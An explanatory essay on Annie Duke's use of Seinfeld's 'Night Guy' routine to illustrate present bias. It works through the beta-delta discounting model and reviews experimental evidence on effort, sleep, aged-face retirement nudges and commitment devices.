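# Night Jerry and Morning Jerry: Annie Duke's parable of present bias

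## Seinfeld's joke and what Annie Duke draws from it

Night Jerry and Morning Jerry are the comedian Jerry Seinfeld late at night and early the next morning. Annie Duke, a writer on decision-making and former professional poker player, took the idea from a stand-up routine. In *Thinking in Bets*, Duke (2018) uses it to describe how people often favor their present self and leave their future self to deal with the consequences, and to explain why they sleep too little and save too little for old age. Economists and psychologists study the same conflict under more precise names, some of which fit the parable better than others.

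### The joke

The routine opens "The Glasses", an episode of the television comedy *Seinfeld* that NBC broadcast on 30 September 1993. Seinfeld complains that he never gets enough sleep. He stays up late because at that hour he is Night Guy, who likes staying up. Night Guy considers getting up after five hours' sleep to be Morning Guy's problem. Morning Guy wakes up groggy and exhausted, and hates Night Guy.

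Duke ends her quotation there, but the routine continues. Mark Schiffman quoted more of it in a 2016 post for the Albert Ellis Institute, a psychotherapy organisation. Morning Guy's only means of revenge is to oversleep so often that a third character, Day Guy, loses his job, which leaves Night Guy with no money to go out.

The ending makes the joke better, but it also complicates the theory. Morning Guy can't undo what Night Guy has already enjoyed. He can only threaten to spoil a later night, and the threat works only if Night Guy cares about having money then. If Night Guy is a single character who comes back every evening, he probably does care, since he will want to go out on those evenings too. He is then selfish about mornings but quite far-sighted about nights, and he and Morning Guy might strike a bargain. But if Night Guy is only the Jerry of tonight, next month's lack of money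 is someone else's problem, and he can ignore it as he ignores the morning alarm. Duke reads him this second way, as the present self, which means the revenge deters nobody.

Another difficulty is that oversleeping is pleasant. Morning Guy gets an extra hour in bed and leaves Day Guy to face the boss, which is the same trick Night Guy played on him. In the full version of the joke, no Jerry is prudent, and each leaves the consequences to the next.

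### Duke's argument

Duke studied English and psychology at Columbia, then cognitive psychology at the University of Pennsylvania, where she completed the doctoral course work but fell ill just before finishing her dissertation. She moved to Montana, needed money, and began playing poker in the basement of a bar in Billings. Her poker career lasted about twenty years. A hand takes about two minutes and can involve up to twenty decisions, and players win or lose chips immediately. Duke points out that away from the table, the consequences of a choice may take years to show. For example, a boss who ignores an intern's ideas may not learn that this was a mistake until the intern is running a competitor.

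The passage on Seinfeld, headed "Night Jerry", comes early in the book's sixth and last chapter, "Adventures in Mental Time Travel". By mental time travel Duke means imagining one's past or future self while making a decision. She begins the chapter with the rule in the *Back to the Future* films that a time traveller must never meet himself. She argues that people in ordinary life should do the opposite and imagine their past and future selves as often as they can, because they decide badly when they leave those selves out.

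Duke argues that Night Jerry will always want to stay up, and that if Morning Jerry has no say, Night Jerry will get his way regardless of what is best for Jerry in the long run. She calls this temporal discounting and thinks everybody does it. Her examples include Walter Mischel's experiments at Stanford, in which small children could have one marshmallow now or two if they waited alone for up to twenty minutes, and American military employees who took heavily reduced lump sums instead of annuities.

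Duke sees saving for retirement as the same problem stretched over decades. People enjoy spending the money today, and their seventy-year-old selves will miss it. She cites an estimate from Boston College's Center for Retirement Research that roughly half of working households will be unable to maintain their standard of living in retirement. That estimate alone doesn't show that present bias is to blame, because people fall short for other reasons too. When Duke (2023) asked Hal Hershfield, who studies these choices at UCLA, he began by noting that employers have shifted the job of saving onto workers, and that people live longer but still retire at about the same age. He also excluded anyone who needs the money for food. In his account, the Night Jerry problem concerns discretionary money, such as the difference in price between a sensible car and one slightly out of reach.

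Duke's first remedy is to have Night Jerry imagine the morning. She explains that remembering the past and picturing the future use the same brain network, which includes the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. She takes this to mean that picturing the future engages the slow, deliberate thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 2. Night Jerry can recall the appointments he slept through and the meetings he dozed in, and use those memories to picture tomorrow.

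The brain research gives this little support. It shows where in the brain the imagining happens, but not that anyone goes to bed earlier as a result. Duke concedes in a footnote that deliberate thinkers are biased too, and that the people most skilled with numbers were the most inclined to bend them towards what they already believed. The joke raises another difficulty, because Night Guy already knows he will get five hours of sleep and doesn't care. Imagining the morning will only change what he does if it makes him feel something about what he already knows.

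Retirement is harder still to imagine, because a thirty-year-old has no memories of being seventy to draw on. For this, Duke turns to software that ages a photograph of the saver's face. In the 2023 conversation, she suggested that people may be worse at simulating a future when they have little past experience to go on. She knows how she will feel the day after eating a cupcake because she has eaten plenty of them. Hershfield agreed, and said that somebody wondering whether to move from Los Angeles to Portland might do better to ask a person who has already done it.

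Morning Jerry regrets the late night when it is too late to do anything about it. Duke wants people to feel that regret before they choose. One method is the business writer Suzy Welch's 10-10-10 routine, in which people ask what each option will lead to in ten minutes, ten months and ten years. Duke adds a backward version, in which they ask how they would feel today if they had made the decision ten minutes, ten months or ten years ago. At the poker table, she used a loss limit agreed with herself and a group of fellow players. If she went past it, she would have to explain why, so she rehearsed that conversation before buying more chips. She set a similar limit on time because she had noticed that after six to eight hours she was no longer a good judge of how well she was playing.

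It's hard to say how much of the loss limit's effect, if it had one, came from mental time travel, because Duke's poker friends really were going to question her, whereas Morning Jerry can never question Night Jerry. Someone who copies the technique without such friends has a weaker version of it.

Duke's argument ends with what she calls a Ulysses contract, after the Homeric hero who had his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering for the rocks. Economists call this a commitment device, an arrangement made now that removes or penalises an option later. Duke's examples vary in strictness. A drinker who takes a hired car to the bar has no car to drive home. A house buyer who fixes a top price before the bidding starts is bound only by his own promise. Some of her contracts make a good choice easier, such as carrying healthy snacks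 to the shopping mall, and most of them leave a way out. Someone who throws away all the ice cream in the house can still order more. Duke values these contracts because breaking one takes some effort, which makes a person stop and think.

Duke says that emotional, irrational decisions "will happen less often" with a contract of this kind, but that it won't prevent all of them. Earlier in the chapter she says the same of all her techniques, adding that small improvements compound over a life. Her claim is about frequency, so researchers can test it by counting lapses, though Duke herself supports it with illustrations.

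Someone also has to sign the Ulysses contract before the temptation begins, as Ulysses gave his orders before the Sirens sang. In Duke's version, neither Jerry can very well do this, because Night Jerry doesn't want the contract and Morning Jerry comes too late. Seinfeld's routine also has Day Guy, who at lunchtime might want an early night and be able to arrange one. Duke cut him along with the ending, though the contract, her best remedy, depends on him.

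### Discounting, present bias and the change of mind

Day Guy also helps show where Duke's terminology is imprecise. Temporal discounting, in the ordinary sense, means valuing a reward less because it comes later, which is not in itself a mistake. Hershfield told Duke that a person offered $100 now or $100 in a week should of course take the money now. He starts to worry when someone chooses $100 now over $500 next week, though even then he makes an exception for somebody who desperately needs the cash.

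Present bias is narrower. It is the extra weight people give to what happens now, beyond any steady discounting of later times. Pushing Hershfield's offer into the future separates the two. Suppose the person who grabbed the $100 must now choose between $100 in a year and $500 in a year and a week. Someone who discounts every week of waiting by the same enormous fraction will pick the $100 again, because the larger sum still takes an extra week. This person is extremely impatient but consistent. A person with present bias may well choose the $500, because neither sum is available now and a week's wait a year away looks trivial. But when the year has passed and the $100 is available immediately, he takes it. This switch from preferring the larger, later reward when both are distant to preferring the smaller, sooner one when it is at hand is called a preference reversal.

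Duke defines temporal discounting as the tendency to favour the present self at the expense of the future self. Taken literally, this definition covers the sensible person who wants $100 today instead of next week, the consistent spendthrift, and the man who resolves every afternoon to go to bed early and never does. Duke is mainly concerned with the last of these, and her remedies make most sense for him. A Ulysses contract, in which a person commits himself in advance, is useful only to someone whose preferences are going to reverse. The consistent spendthrift has no use for one because he will want the same things later as he does now.

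Duke shows some awareness of the distinction. In her telling, the future self first pleads "don't discount!" and then settles for "don't discount so much!", and she describes the discount people accept as irrationally large. But the book's index has an entry for temporal discounting and none for present bias. Both terms appear in the 2023 conversation, where Hershfield explains present bias as giving too much weight to what one is experiencing right now when choosing between now and later. He calls the harmful kind of temporal discounting "excessive", which still partly blurs the two ideas, because how steeply a person discounts is a separate question from whether he will stick to his own plan.

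Seinfeld's routine doesn't show which of these faults Night Guy has. The morning's misery doesn't prove that staying up was a mistake, because by then the fun is over and only the tiredness remains. Even a man with perfectly consistent preferences who stayed up late would wish he had slept. We would need to know what Jerry wanted at noon, which Seinfeld leaves out. Decision Science News' *Contracts to fight procrastination* includes this earlier preference in a similar story. On Sunday a man plans to go to bed early on Thursday and be at the gym on Friday morning, listening to Italian lessons on the StairMaster. On Thursday evening, at dinner with a client, he says yes to dessert, coffee, a liqueur and then the pub. If he knew on Sunday roughly what the dinner would be like, then nothing has changed except that Thursday has arrived, and his preference has reversed.

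### Other writers and the same joke

According to Schiffman, Howard Rachlin, a Stony Brook psychologist who studied self-control, drew a lesson from the routine before Duke did, in a podcast a few years before 2016. His moral was friendlier, because he wanted the different selves to work as a team. He offered his own writing habits as a model. He found it hard to start but easy to continue, so at the end of a session the productive writer would leave an outline for the procrastinator who had to begin the next day. The self who finds the work easy does some of it for the self who doesn't, without binding or frightening him, much as Duke's shopper packs the snacks beforehand.

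Big Think's Martin Gonzalez, who helped to create a Google project on effective startup founders, has applied the routine to startups. In a February 2026 *New York Times* newsletter, *Future Perfect* (Kirsch, 2026) used it, as Duke had, to illustrate temporal discounting. Almost every night, Kirsch loads the dishwasher, wipes the counters and straightens the cushions, though she would prefer to leave it all, because she knows that her future self hates waking up to a mess. Then she gets into bed and stays up late with books and true-crime documentaries, knowing that her future self also hates being tired. Both choices involve a trade-off between the same evening and the same morning. A single discount rate, applied to everything that comes later, would have trouble explaining why she puts the morning first when she cleans but not when she stays up, unless she minds the dirty dishes far more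 than the lost sleep.

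## Present bias: the model and the measurements

Economists usually describe the conflict between Jerry at noon and Jerry at midnight with two numbers. One is δ (delta), an ordinary discount factor, which shrinks a benefit once for every period of waiting. The other is β (beta), which shrinks everything that isn't happening now by the same fraction, however far off it is. If u(0) is what a person enjoys now, u(1) what he enjoys one period later, and so on, the value of a plan at the moment of choosing is

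u(0) + β[δu(1) + δ²u(2) + δ³u(3) + …]

A person has present bias when β is below 1 and discounts the future at a steady rate when β is 1. David Laibson applied the formula to individual choice in 1997, borrowing it from earlier work on saving between generations.

### Night Jerry's arithmetic

Suppose staying up gives Jerry 10 units of pleasure tonight and 12 units of misery tomorrow. Let δ be 1, so that he doesn't mind waiting as such, and let β be 0.7. At noon, the evening and the morning are both in the future, so β reduces the pleasure to 7 and the misery to 8.4, and he plans an early night. At midnight, the pleasure is immediate and counts in full, while the misery is still in the future. He now compares 10 with 8.4 and stays up, although nothing has changed except how near the evening and the morning are.

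This reversal happens only if 12β is less than 10, so β must be below about 0.83. With a β of 0.9, the harm of the bad morning would weigh 10.8 at midnight, and Jerry would go to bed as planned. The threshold is lower when the morning is worse. If the harm were 20, even a β of 0.7 would leave it weighing 14, and he would go to bed. Present bias therefore overturns plans when the harm and the benefit of staying up are fairly close. A Jerry with a β of 0.7 will stay up when the harm is up to 1.43 times the benefit, and one with a β of 0.9 only when it is up to 1.11 times the benefit.

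The same arithmetic shows why steady discounting, where β is 1, never produces a reversal by itself. If midnight is one period after noon and the morning is two, Jerry compares 10δ with 12δ² at noon and 10 with 12δ at midnight. The second comparison is the first divided by δ, so he makes the same choice both times. If δ is below 0.83, he plans at noon to stay up and does so at midnight.

The calculation assumes that at noon the evening already counts as "later", but people may not separate now from later as sharply as the formula does. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, cites work by the economist Ned Augenblick in which present bias faded within three days, most of it within two. Jerry may therefore already feel some of the evening's temptation at noon. If so, a plan he made on Sunday for Thursday would be better evidence of what he wants when the evening is still far off.

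### Naive and sophisticated Jerry

Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin distinguished in 1999 between people who foresee their own present bias and people who don't. A naive Jerry has a β of 0.7 but believes it is 1. At noon he expects that at midnight he will compare 10 with 12 and go to bed, so he takes no precautions. A sophisticated Jerry knows his β is 0.7 and expects to stay up unless something stops him. He might arrange a fine for staying up, payable the next day. The fine would have to be about 2.3 or more, because that raises the next day's loss from 12 to 14.3, and 0.7 × 14.3 is just over 10. He then goes to bed and never pays the fine.

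Partial awareness of present bias can be worse than none. Suppose Jerry believes his β is 0.8. He correctly expects to stay up, since 0.8 × 12 is 9.6, but he thinks a fine of 1 will be enough to stop him, since 0.8 × 13 is 10.4. At midnight his real β of 0.7 reduces the 13 to 9.1, so he stays up and owes the fine, which leaves him worse off than the naive Jerry who arranged nothing.

### From hypothetical dollars to dull work

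Much of the early evidence for present bias came from questions about money. In a 1995 experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, which Reddinger recounts, 82% of people preferred $50 now to $55 in four weeks, but only 37% preferred $50 in 26 weeks to $55 in 30 weeks. When people had only a 50% chance of getting each prize, the figures were 39% and 33%, so the gap nearly disappeared. The prizes were hypothetical, and different people answered each version, so the experiment did not observe anyone changing their mind.

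Measuring present bias with money is also awkward. People with savings or a credit card can spend before a payment arrives, so they may not enjoy the money on the date they receive it. They may also doubt that the experimenter will pay in four weeks. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger avoided these problems in *Working Over Time*, a 2013 working paper that became a journal article in 2015, by asking people to schedule tedious work instead.

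One hundred and two people joined a seven-week experiment at Berkeley in which the work was copying blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris. In the first week, participants divided tasks between the second and third weeks, at several exchange rates between sooner and later work. In the second week, on the day the sooner work was due, they divided the tasks again. A random draw then selected one of these choices, which they had to carry out. Everyone who finished received $100 at the end, so nobody could earn more by working sooner or later. Participants assigned about 9% more work to the sooner date when they chose a week ahead than when they chose on the day. Reddinger gives the β as 0.89. When the same people divided cash payments between dates, their β was 0.974, and with three-week delays alone it was 0.988, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1.

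In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) also asked people to forecast their own choices. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which gave a β of 0.83, almost exactly Jerry's threshold. According to the version of the abstract on Rabin's Harvard page, participants understood only 9–18% of their present bias. In the model's terms, they believed their β was about 0.97 or 0.98. In a similar experiment, Fedyk found that people showed virtually no awareness of their own present bias but expected it in others.

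Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found more self-knowledge in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*. They objected that the earlier forecasting studies had assumed people were equally biased about work and money. They ran a three-day online experiment with all payment on the third day, which let them separate the two biases. For work, β was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the specification, and participants believed theirs was between 0.80 and 0.88. For money, β was close to 1. The range of believed values includes Jerry's threshold. If he believed his β was 0.80, he would expect to stay up and might do something about it, but if he believed it was 0.88, he would expect to go to bed.

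These estimates come from 80 of the 138 people recruited. The rest dropped out or were excluded because their choices were the most erratic, such as often offering less work for a higher wage. The difference between the actual and the believed β wasn't statistically significant. When Cerrone and colleagues estimated β for each person separately, the median was 0.91, so a typical participant was less biased than the pooled figure suggests.

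*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) collected 220 estimates from 28 articles on experiments in which people divided money or work between dates. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely, and researchers had reported present bias somewhat selectively. Reddinger puts its average for work at 0.89, or between 0.90 and 0.99 after various corrections for selective reporting. A later meta-analysis of twelve studies of work, by Stephen Cheung, Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang, gave 0.82.

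Nearly all these experiments may understate the pull of a real temptation, because any one choice had only a small chance of taking effect. Reddinger tested this with online workers who counted zeros in strings of digits. On a Monday they divided 360 of these tasks between that Wednesday and the next, and on the first Wednesday they chose again. In the usual design, where each choice had a 10% chance of taking effect, β was 0.895. Among workers who knew that their Wednesday choice would definitely take effect, it was 0.281. The second estimate is rough, but its whole margin of error, from about zero to 0.65, lies below Jerry's threshold. Certainty may not fully explain the difference, since β was almost as low, at 0.336, in a group whose choice had a 50% chance of taking effect.

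The table applies these estimates to Jerry's choice at midnight, when staying up is worth 10.

| Estimate for work | β | Weight of a morning that costs 12 | Night Jerry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | 0.89 | 10.7 | goes to bed |
| Augenblick and Rabin | 0.83 | 9.96 | stays up, barely |
| Imai and colleagues, corrected | 0.90–0.99 | 10.8–11.9 | goes to bed |
| Cerrone and colleagues | 0.70–0.79 | 8.4–9.5 | stays up |
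| Reddinger, 10% chance of counting | 0.895 | 10.7 | goes to bed |
| Reddinger, certain to count | 0.281 | 3.4 | stays up |

The 10 and the 12 are invented, so the last column is not a forecast. But if β is usually near 0.9, present bias explains only late nights whose harm the next day slightly outweighs their enjoyment. The man in Jerry's joke ruins every morning, so accounting for him would require a β closer to Reddinger's lower figure, or some other explanation. Counting zeros is also not much like watching television at midnight, and none of these studies measured anyone's bedtime.

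### The student sleep experiment

In *Why Don't We Sleep Enough?*, Avery, Giuntella and Jiao (2025) measured bedtimes. Their fuller 2022 working paper covers 508 students at Oxford and Pittsburgh who wore Fitbits for eight or fifteen weeks. The researchers advertised a study of wearable devices and general health to avoid attracting people with a special interest in sleep. At the start, the students slept about 6.9 hours on weeknights, though more than 90% said their ideal was over seven.

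After two weeks of ordinary sleep, students in the treatment groups set sleep targets each Monday for three weeks. They chose a bedtime between 10 pm and 1 am and a sleep duration between seven and nine hours, and these targets applied from Monday to Thursday night. In the main version at Pittsburgh, students started each week with $15, gained $3.75 for every night they met both targets and lost $3.75 for every night they missed either. The researchers later picked one of the three weeks at random and paid students for that week.

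The payments modestly improved students' sleep. In the rounds with a randomly assigned control group, paid students were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to sleep between seven and nine hours on a given night, from a base of about 42%. They were about 4 points less likely to sleep under six hours. They went to bed about 25 minutes earlier but also got up earlier, so their average sleep rose by only 5 to 7 minutes. Some of the improvement outlasted the payments, and in the final round it lasted six more weeks, until classes ended. A small group who set targets without being offered money showed no significant change.

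The paid students reported in their diaries about 40 minutes less screen time a day and no significant change in studying, work or time with friends. They seem to have given up the things Night Jerry stays up for. That doesn't prove they had present bias, because a person with consistent preferences would also watch fewer videos if paid to sleep.

The choice of targets is better evidence. A student who only wanted the money should always have picked the easiest targets, 1 am and seven hours. About 60% chose something stricter at least once, and 20% did so every week. In a follow-up survey, 92% of those who had chosen stricter targets said they wanted to motivate themselves, and 2% said they wanted to please the researchers. However, a stricter target reduced a student's earnings only if the student missed it. When Avery and colleagues offered some students a contract that added a penalty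 for missed nights but no extra reward, only 7% took it.

Many of the students who committed themselves were like the Jerry whose fine was too small. They missed their stricter targets more than half the time and earned about $10 a week less than they would have with the easiest targets. They were still about 8 percentage points more likely than other treated students to sleep seven to nine hours. But they had chosen the strict targets, so they may already have been keener to sleep.

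The researchers also varied the hour at which they emailed the weekly survey, from 6 am to 3 pm. Of the students who answered before 3 pm, 51% set a bedtime earlier than 1 am, compared with 42% of those who answered later. Students who were sent the email before noon were also more likely to set an early bedtime. The model predicts this pattern if the evening starts to feel like the present as it approaches, and the results suggest that Day Guy should make his arrangements in the morning.

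Avery and colleagues found much weaker evidence when they measured present bias directly, using choices about money. The most biased quarter of students were 16% less likely to report sleeping seven to nine hours, but the estimate was imprecise. Temptation also didn't explain every missed target. When asked for the main reason, 47.5% said they had chosen to do something they preferred, and another 47.5% blamed outside demands such as homework. Those who blamed outside demands may have made a choice they would also have endorsed earlier.

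Overconfidence was easier to see. In the last round, students predicted they would average 7.5 hours of sleep a night over the next two weeks, but they averaged 6.9. In the first week of payments, 70% overestimated how many nights they would meet their targets, and 70% still did in the third week, after two rounds of feedback. Strict targets made no difference to the sleep of students who overestimated how long they slept.

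### The military lump sums

Duke's evidence includes American military personnel who took lump sums instead of annuities in the 1990s. She puts the lump sums at $2.5 billion and the discount at 40%, which implies that the annuities were worth about $4.2 billion and that the personnel gave up about $1.7 billion. *The Personal Discount Rate* (2001), John Warner and Saul Pleeter's study of the programme, reports a matching saving to taxpayers. More than 65,000 people leaving the forces had to choose between the two options. The annuity was the better deal for anyone whose yearly discount rate was below about 17%, yet most took the lump sum, including about half the officers and more than nine in ten of the enlisted personnel.

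Duke's figures are right, but they don't show that anyone had present bias. A 40% discount could come from a β of about 0.6 with no steady discounting beyond the market interest rate, or from a β of 1 with a steady discount rate of 20% a year. People leaving the forces were also about to lose their pay, and some may have needed the cash to move house or retrain. For someone with credit-card debt at 18%, taking the lump sum was sensible. To detect present bias, Warner and Pleeter would have had to ask the same people for their choice well before they left, and then see who changed their minds.

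### Other explanations

Delay usually brings risk, so people may choose what is available now because it is certain. In experiments by James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger that Augenblick and colleagues describe, people preferred a certain sooner payment to a later one with an 80% chance of arriving. They became more patient when the sooner payment had a 50% chance and the later one 40%, although the later payment was still four-fifths as likely as the sooner one. Keren and Roelofsma's results fit this pattern well, and some of the present bias they found may have been a preference for certainty.

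This explains Night Jerry less well, since he has little doubt he'll be tired. It also doesn't fit Reddinger's workers well, because they had to finish the tasks they postponed or lose a bonus. Certainty did affect their choices, but it seems to have made their present bias stronger. Real temptations tend to be both immediate and certain, and both qualities may contribute to Jerry's bad nights.

Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea argued in *Complexity and Time* (2023) that much apparent present bias comes from the difficulty of the calculation. They asked people to value payments that shrank by a fixed percentage several times over but were paid immediately. People made the same pattern of errors as in choices about delayed money, and those who made more errors in one task tended to make more in the other. This is a serious problem for estimates based on dollars, but less so for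 the Berkeley experiment, where people faced the same calculation a week ahead and on the day, and postponed more work on the day. Difficulty could still explain some of that result, because work due now may be easier to evaluate than work due next week.

People can also change their plans because they learn something. A participant may find on the day that he has a headache or an essay due. Cerrone and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Philipp Strack and Dmitry Taubinsky showed that when researchers know only which option people preferred at each date, such news can often explain a reversal just as well as present bias can. Researchers can solve this problem by measuring how much people would pay for one option over the other, but few of the older studies did.

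Gibson, Zachary Breig and Jeffrey Shrader argued that optimism helps explain procrastination. Someone who overestimates his free time tomorrow will put work off until then, even if he gives the present no special weight. People should respond differently to information about their own past choices depending on whether optimism or present bias is the cause, and the responses in their experiment ruled out present bias as the only cause. The researchers suggest that showing people their own record could reduce procrastination. The sleep experiment is less encouraging, because most students still predicted too many successes for the following week after seeing how often they had missed their targets.

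## Do pictures of the future self and binding promises work?

In the worked example, Night Jerry stays up because at midnight the morning's misery weighs only 8.4, against 10 for the evening's pleasure. One of Duke's two remedies, picturing the morning, should make him care more about it, raising the 8.4 above 10. The other, a commitment device, leaves his feelings as they are but removes or penalizes some of his options. It can therefore work even if he doesn't care about the morning at all by midnight, provided he cared earlier and set up the device then.

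### The virtual mirror

Duke cites a virtual reality experiment as evidence for picturing the future self. She reports that people who saw aged versions of themselves put an average of $178.10 towards retirement, compared with $73.90 for people who saw their present selves. The published averages are slightly closer, at $172 and $80.

Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues (2011), in *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self*, gave virtual-reality headsets to 50 people with an average age of 20. In a virtual mirror, some saw their current face and others saw it aged to about 70. They looked at it for roughly a minute and answered a few personal questions. Then they took off the headset, imagined unexpectedly receiving $1,000, and divided this hypothetical sum among a present for someone special, a retirement fund, an extravagant occasion and a current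 account.

The result is weaker than the doubling suggests. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.035 from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction they predicted. The usual two-tailed test gives about 0.07, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. People's answers varied so much that the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between $9 less for retirement and $193 more. Even the group shown aged faces put more than four-fifths of the windfall toward things other than retirement.

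Hershfield and colleagues ran three more experiments to rule out other explanations. Participants in the original experiment might have guessed what the researchers wanted, or might have saved more because any elderly face would have made them think of old age. In the next experiment, 21 people saw either their own aged face or a stranger's. The experimenter then pretended the session had finished early and offered them some supposedly unrelated surveys, which contained the questions about money. Those who had seen their own face chose more patiently across three tasks, one of which paid real money, though the combined result again narrowly missed statistical significance.

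In the other two experiments, people used an online slider to choose how much of their pay to save. Students who saw their older face saved 6.8% of an imaginary salary, and those who saw their present face saved 5.2%. But each face smiled when its owner got more money, and people may have moved the slider towards the smile. When the researchers repeated the test on 38 adults with expressionless faces, the figures were 6.2% and 4.4%. All four experiments were small, but they found effects in the same direction, which is better evidence than any one of them alone. However, everybody chose while looking at the face or soon afterwards, and all the retirement saving was hypothetical.

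### Aged faces outside the laboratory

Hershfield and Goldstein later helped test the idea on real savers in *Saving for retirement* (Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues, 2023), a study of 48,853 clients of a Mexican pension fund who used a government savings app. In August 2018, half received eight messages inviting them to see their future self. Anyone who followed the link could take a selfie, see it aged by about 20 years, and read a question about how much to save so that the person in the picture would live well. The other half received ordinary reminders to save.

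The researchers had named two main outcomes in advance: whether clients signed up for recurring deposits and whether they made any voluntary contribution. Neither changed by a statistically significant amount. The researchers then added a third outcome, one-time contributions, which rose from 1.5% of clients (355 people) to 1.7% (412 people). That is about one extra contributor for every 120 of the 6,843 people who took selfies and saw their aged faces.

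The group shown the aged faces paid in 54% more money in total. Robalino and colleagues advise caution about that figure because so few people contributed. Their estimate that a national programme would raise about 470 pesos of savings for each peso spent depends on the same few hundred people. The researchers also can't tell whether the pictures made clients care more about their future selves or merely drew their attention to a decision they usually ignored.

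A smaller field experiment had a similar outcome. *Does enhancing the vividness in connection with the future self increase savings* covers 415 customers of an investment firm, some of whom read a text about their future selves, with or without an aged picture. Those who read the text became more willing to save for retirement, but the amount they invested rose only modestly and briefly. Evidently, thinking about old age can make many people want to save more without changing how much they save by much, and a study that measures only intentions will miss this.

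The pictures may also put people off. Hershfield and colleagues found that expressionless aged faces made people feel closer to their future selves, and that this closeness went with higher saving. In *Emotional reactions to the aged future self matter*, Yeung and Chung (2025) showed 203 Hong Kong workers either an aged photograph or a current one. The aged photographs aroused more negative emotions, and people with those emotions felt less close to their future selves. The workers were 41 on average, about twice the age of the students in the virtual mirror study. Perhaps old age worries people more at 41 than at 20, when it is still a novelty, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

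According to the Stanford Center on Longevity, Hershfield helped to create Future You, a project by UCLA, the MIT Media Lab, Harvard and others that lets people exchange messages with a simulation of themselves at 60 or 80. A language model generates the replies, using answers users have given about their lives. In The Wall Street Journal's *AI has shown me my future*, the simulated 80-year-old self described a home in the suburbs and a trip to Thailand with the grandchildren.

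The chatbot seems to give a young saver the memories of old age they lack, but it invents them. These memories may make old age feel real without making the user's idea of it more accurate, so someone could save for a life unlike the one they will have. A real eighty-year-old would know more about old age. Given the Mexican trial, the useful measure of such a chatbot would be how much its users save, since feeling closer to their future selves may not lead them to deposit money.

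### Big decisions and nightly ones

Hershfield doesn't recommend these exercises for Night Jerry's problem. He told Duke that he likes letters to the future self and aged pictures for "big single-shot moments", such as deciding whether to join a better savings plan. He doubted they would help someone who faces a cupcake every night, because it is hard to keep having the same conversation with oneself.

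This is sensible advice, but the evidence doesn't fully support it. Signing up for recurring deposits is the sort of single decision he had in mind, yet it was one of the outcomes the aged faces failed to change in Mexico. And some of the encouraging results concern everyday temptations. *It will be worth it, in the end*, which reviews experiments on imagining personal future events, cites a meta-analysis in which the technique improved choices about health, such as whether to overeat, as much as choices about money. In one study it describes, people who used the technique consumed fewer calories in a food court.

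That technique has people imagine particular events in their own lives, so it is closer than an aged photograph to what Duke asks of Night Jerry. It is unclear whether it would still work on the fortieth evening, because there is little evidence of lasting effects. In *Interaction with the future self in virtual reality reduces self-defeating behavior*, van Gelder, Cornet and colleagues (2022) had convicted offenders talk with aged versions of themselves. A week later, the offenders reported less drinking and overspending than before. But the study compared these reports with the offenders' own earlier ones, and people who have recently had an earnest talk with their future self may be reluctant to admit to a binge.

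UCLA Anderson Review's *Overcoming Obstacles to Taking Better Care of Your Future Self* describes a student who taped an age-progressed photograph of himself to the refrigerator. He reported that whenever he went down for ice cream, he saw it and walked back upstairs. He had solved Hershfield's problem of repetition by leaving the picture where the temptation was, though one man's success is weak evidence.

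### Who wants to be bound?

A hard commitment device removes an option or attaches a real penalty to it. Hershfield, for example, locks his phone in a timed safe during family hours. A soft device relies on embarrassment, effort or guilt, like the promise Duke's house buyer makes to himself.

In the economists' model, only a sophisticated person should want a hard commitment device, such as a fine. The naive Jerry sees no need for a fine, and it could only hurt a Jerry without present bias, if something unexpected came up. Hershfield told Duke that a device must be painful enough to stop the behaviour but not so painful that nobody adopts it.

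Most people turn these offers down. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) cites 14 studies of devices with penalties that Carrera and colleagues listed in 2022. Take-up ranged from 11% to 73% and averaged 22%. The paper places two of the best-known trials among those with modest take-up: the savings accounts that Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin studied in 2006, and the deposits for smokers that Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman studied in 2010. Both are also standard examples of devices that can work. The smokers agreed to give up some of their savings if they started again, and UCLA Anderson Review reports that those facing the penalty were less likely to relapse.

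Low take-up is a concern because the people who accept commitment devices are not reliably the ones who need them. Carrera and colleagues found little correlation between people's measured present bias and their willingness to commit, and found that people were too optimistic about how often they would go to the gym. In 2019, Sadoff and colleagues, whom DiTraglia and colleagues also cite, found that the people with the least consistent preferences were the least likely to want a commitment. Accepting a device is therefore poor evidence that someone understands his own weakness, since he may have misread the offer or may like the idea of being a person who goes to the gym.

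Success stories are hard to interpret because people choose whether to bind themselves. UCLA Anderson Review describes an analysis of more than 17,000 contracts on StickK, a website where people commit themselves to goals. Fewer than a third of the users risked money, but those who did were 60 percentage points more likely to succeed. However, someone already confident of giving up smoking has less reason to fear losing a deposit.

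### When the promise fails

A randomised trial gave a much smaller figure. For *Appointments*, Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,232 men at high risk of HIV in bars and nightclubs in Zomba, Malawi. Each man was due about $2.76 for taking part, and a little more if he visited a testing clinic. The researchers asked each man whether he wanted to stake half of the $2.76, which he would get back only if he went to a clinic within about two months. They then randomly chose which of the willing men could do so.

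About 51% of the men wanted the device. Offering it raised the share who got tested by 8 percentage points, from 11%. Among the men who wanted it, the gain was 11 to 13 points, about a fifth of the difference on StickK. But for every 100 men offered the device, about 49 enrolled and 29 of those (59%) never went to a clinic and lost their money, while the number tested rose by only 8.

The stake was worth about four-fifths of an average day's income, and the men who lost it got nothing in return. Like the Jerry whose fine was too small, they were only partly aware of their weakness. This trial was not unusual. Derksen and colleagues calculated that in the average study where people stake money on healthy behaviour, 65% of them lose it.

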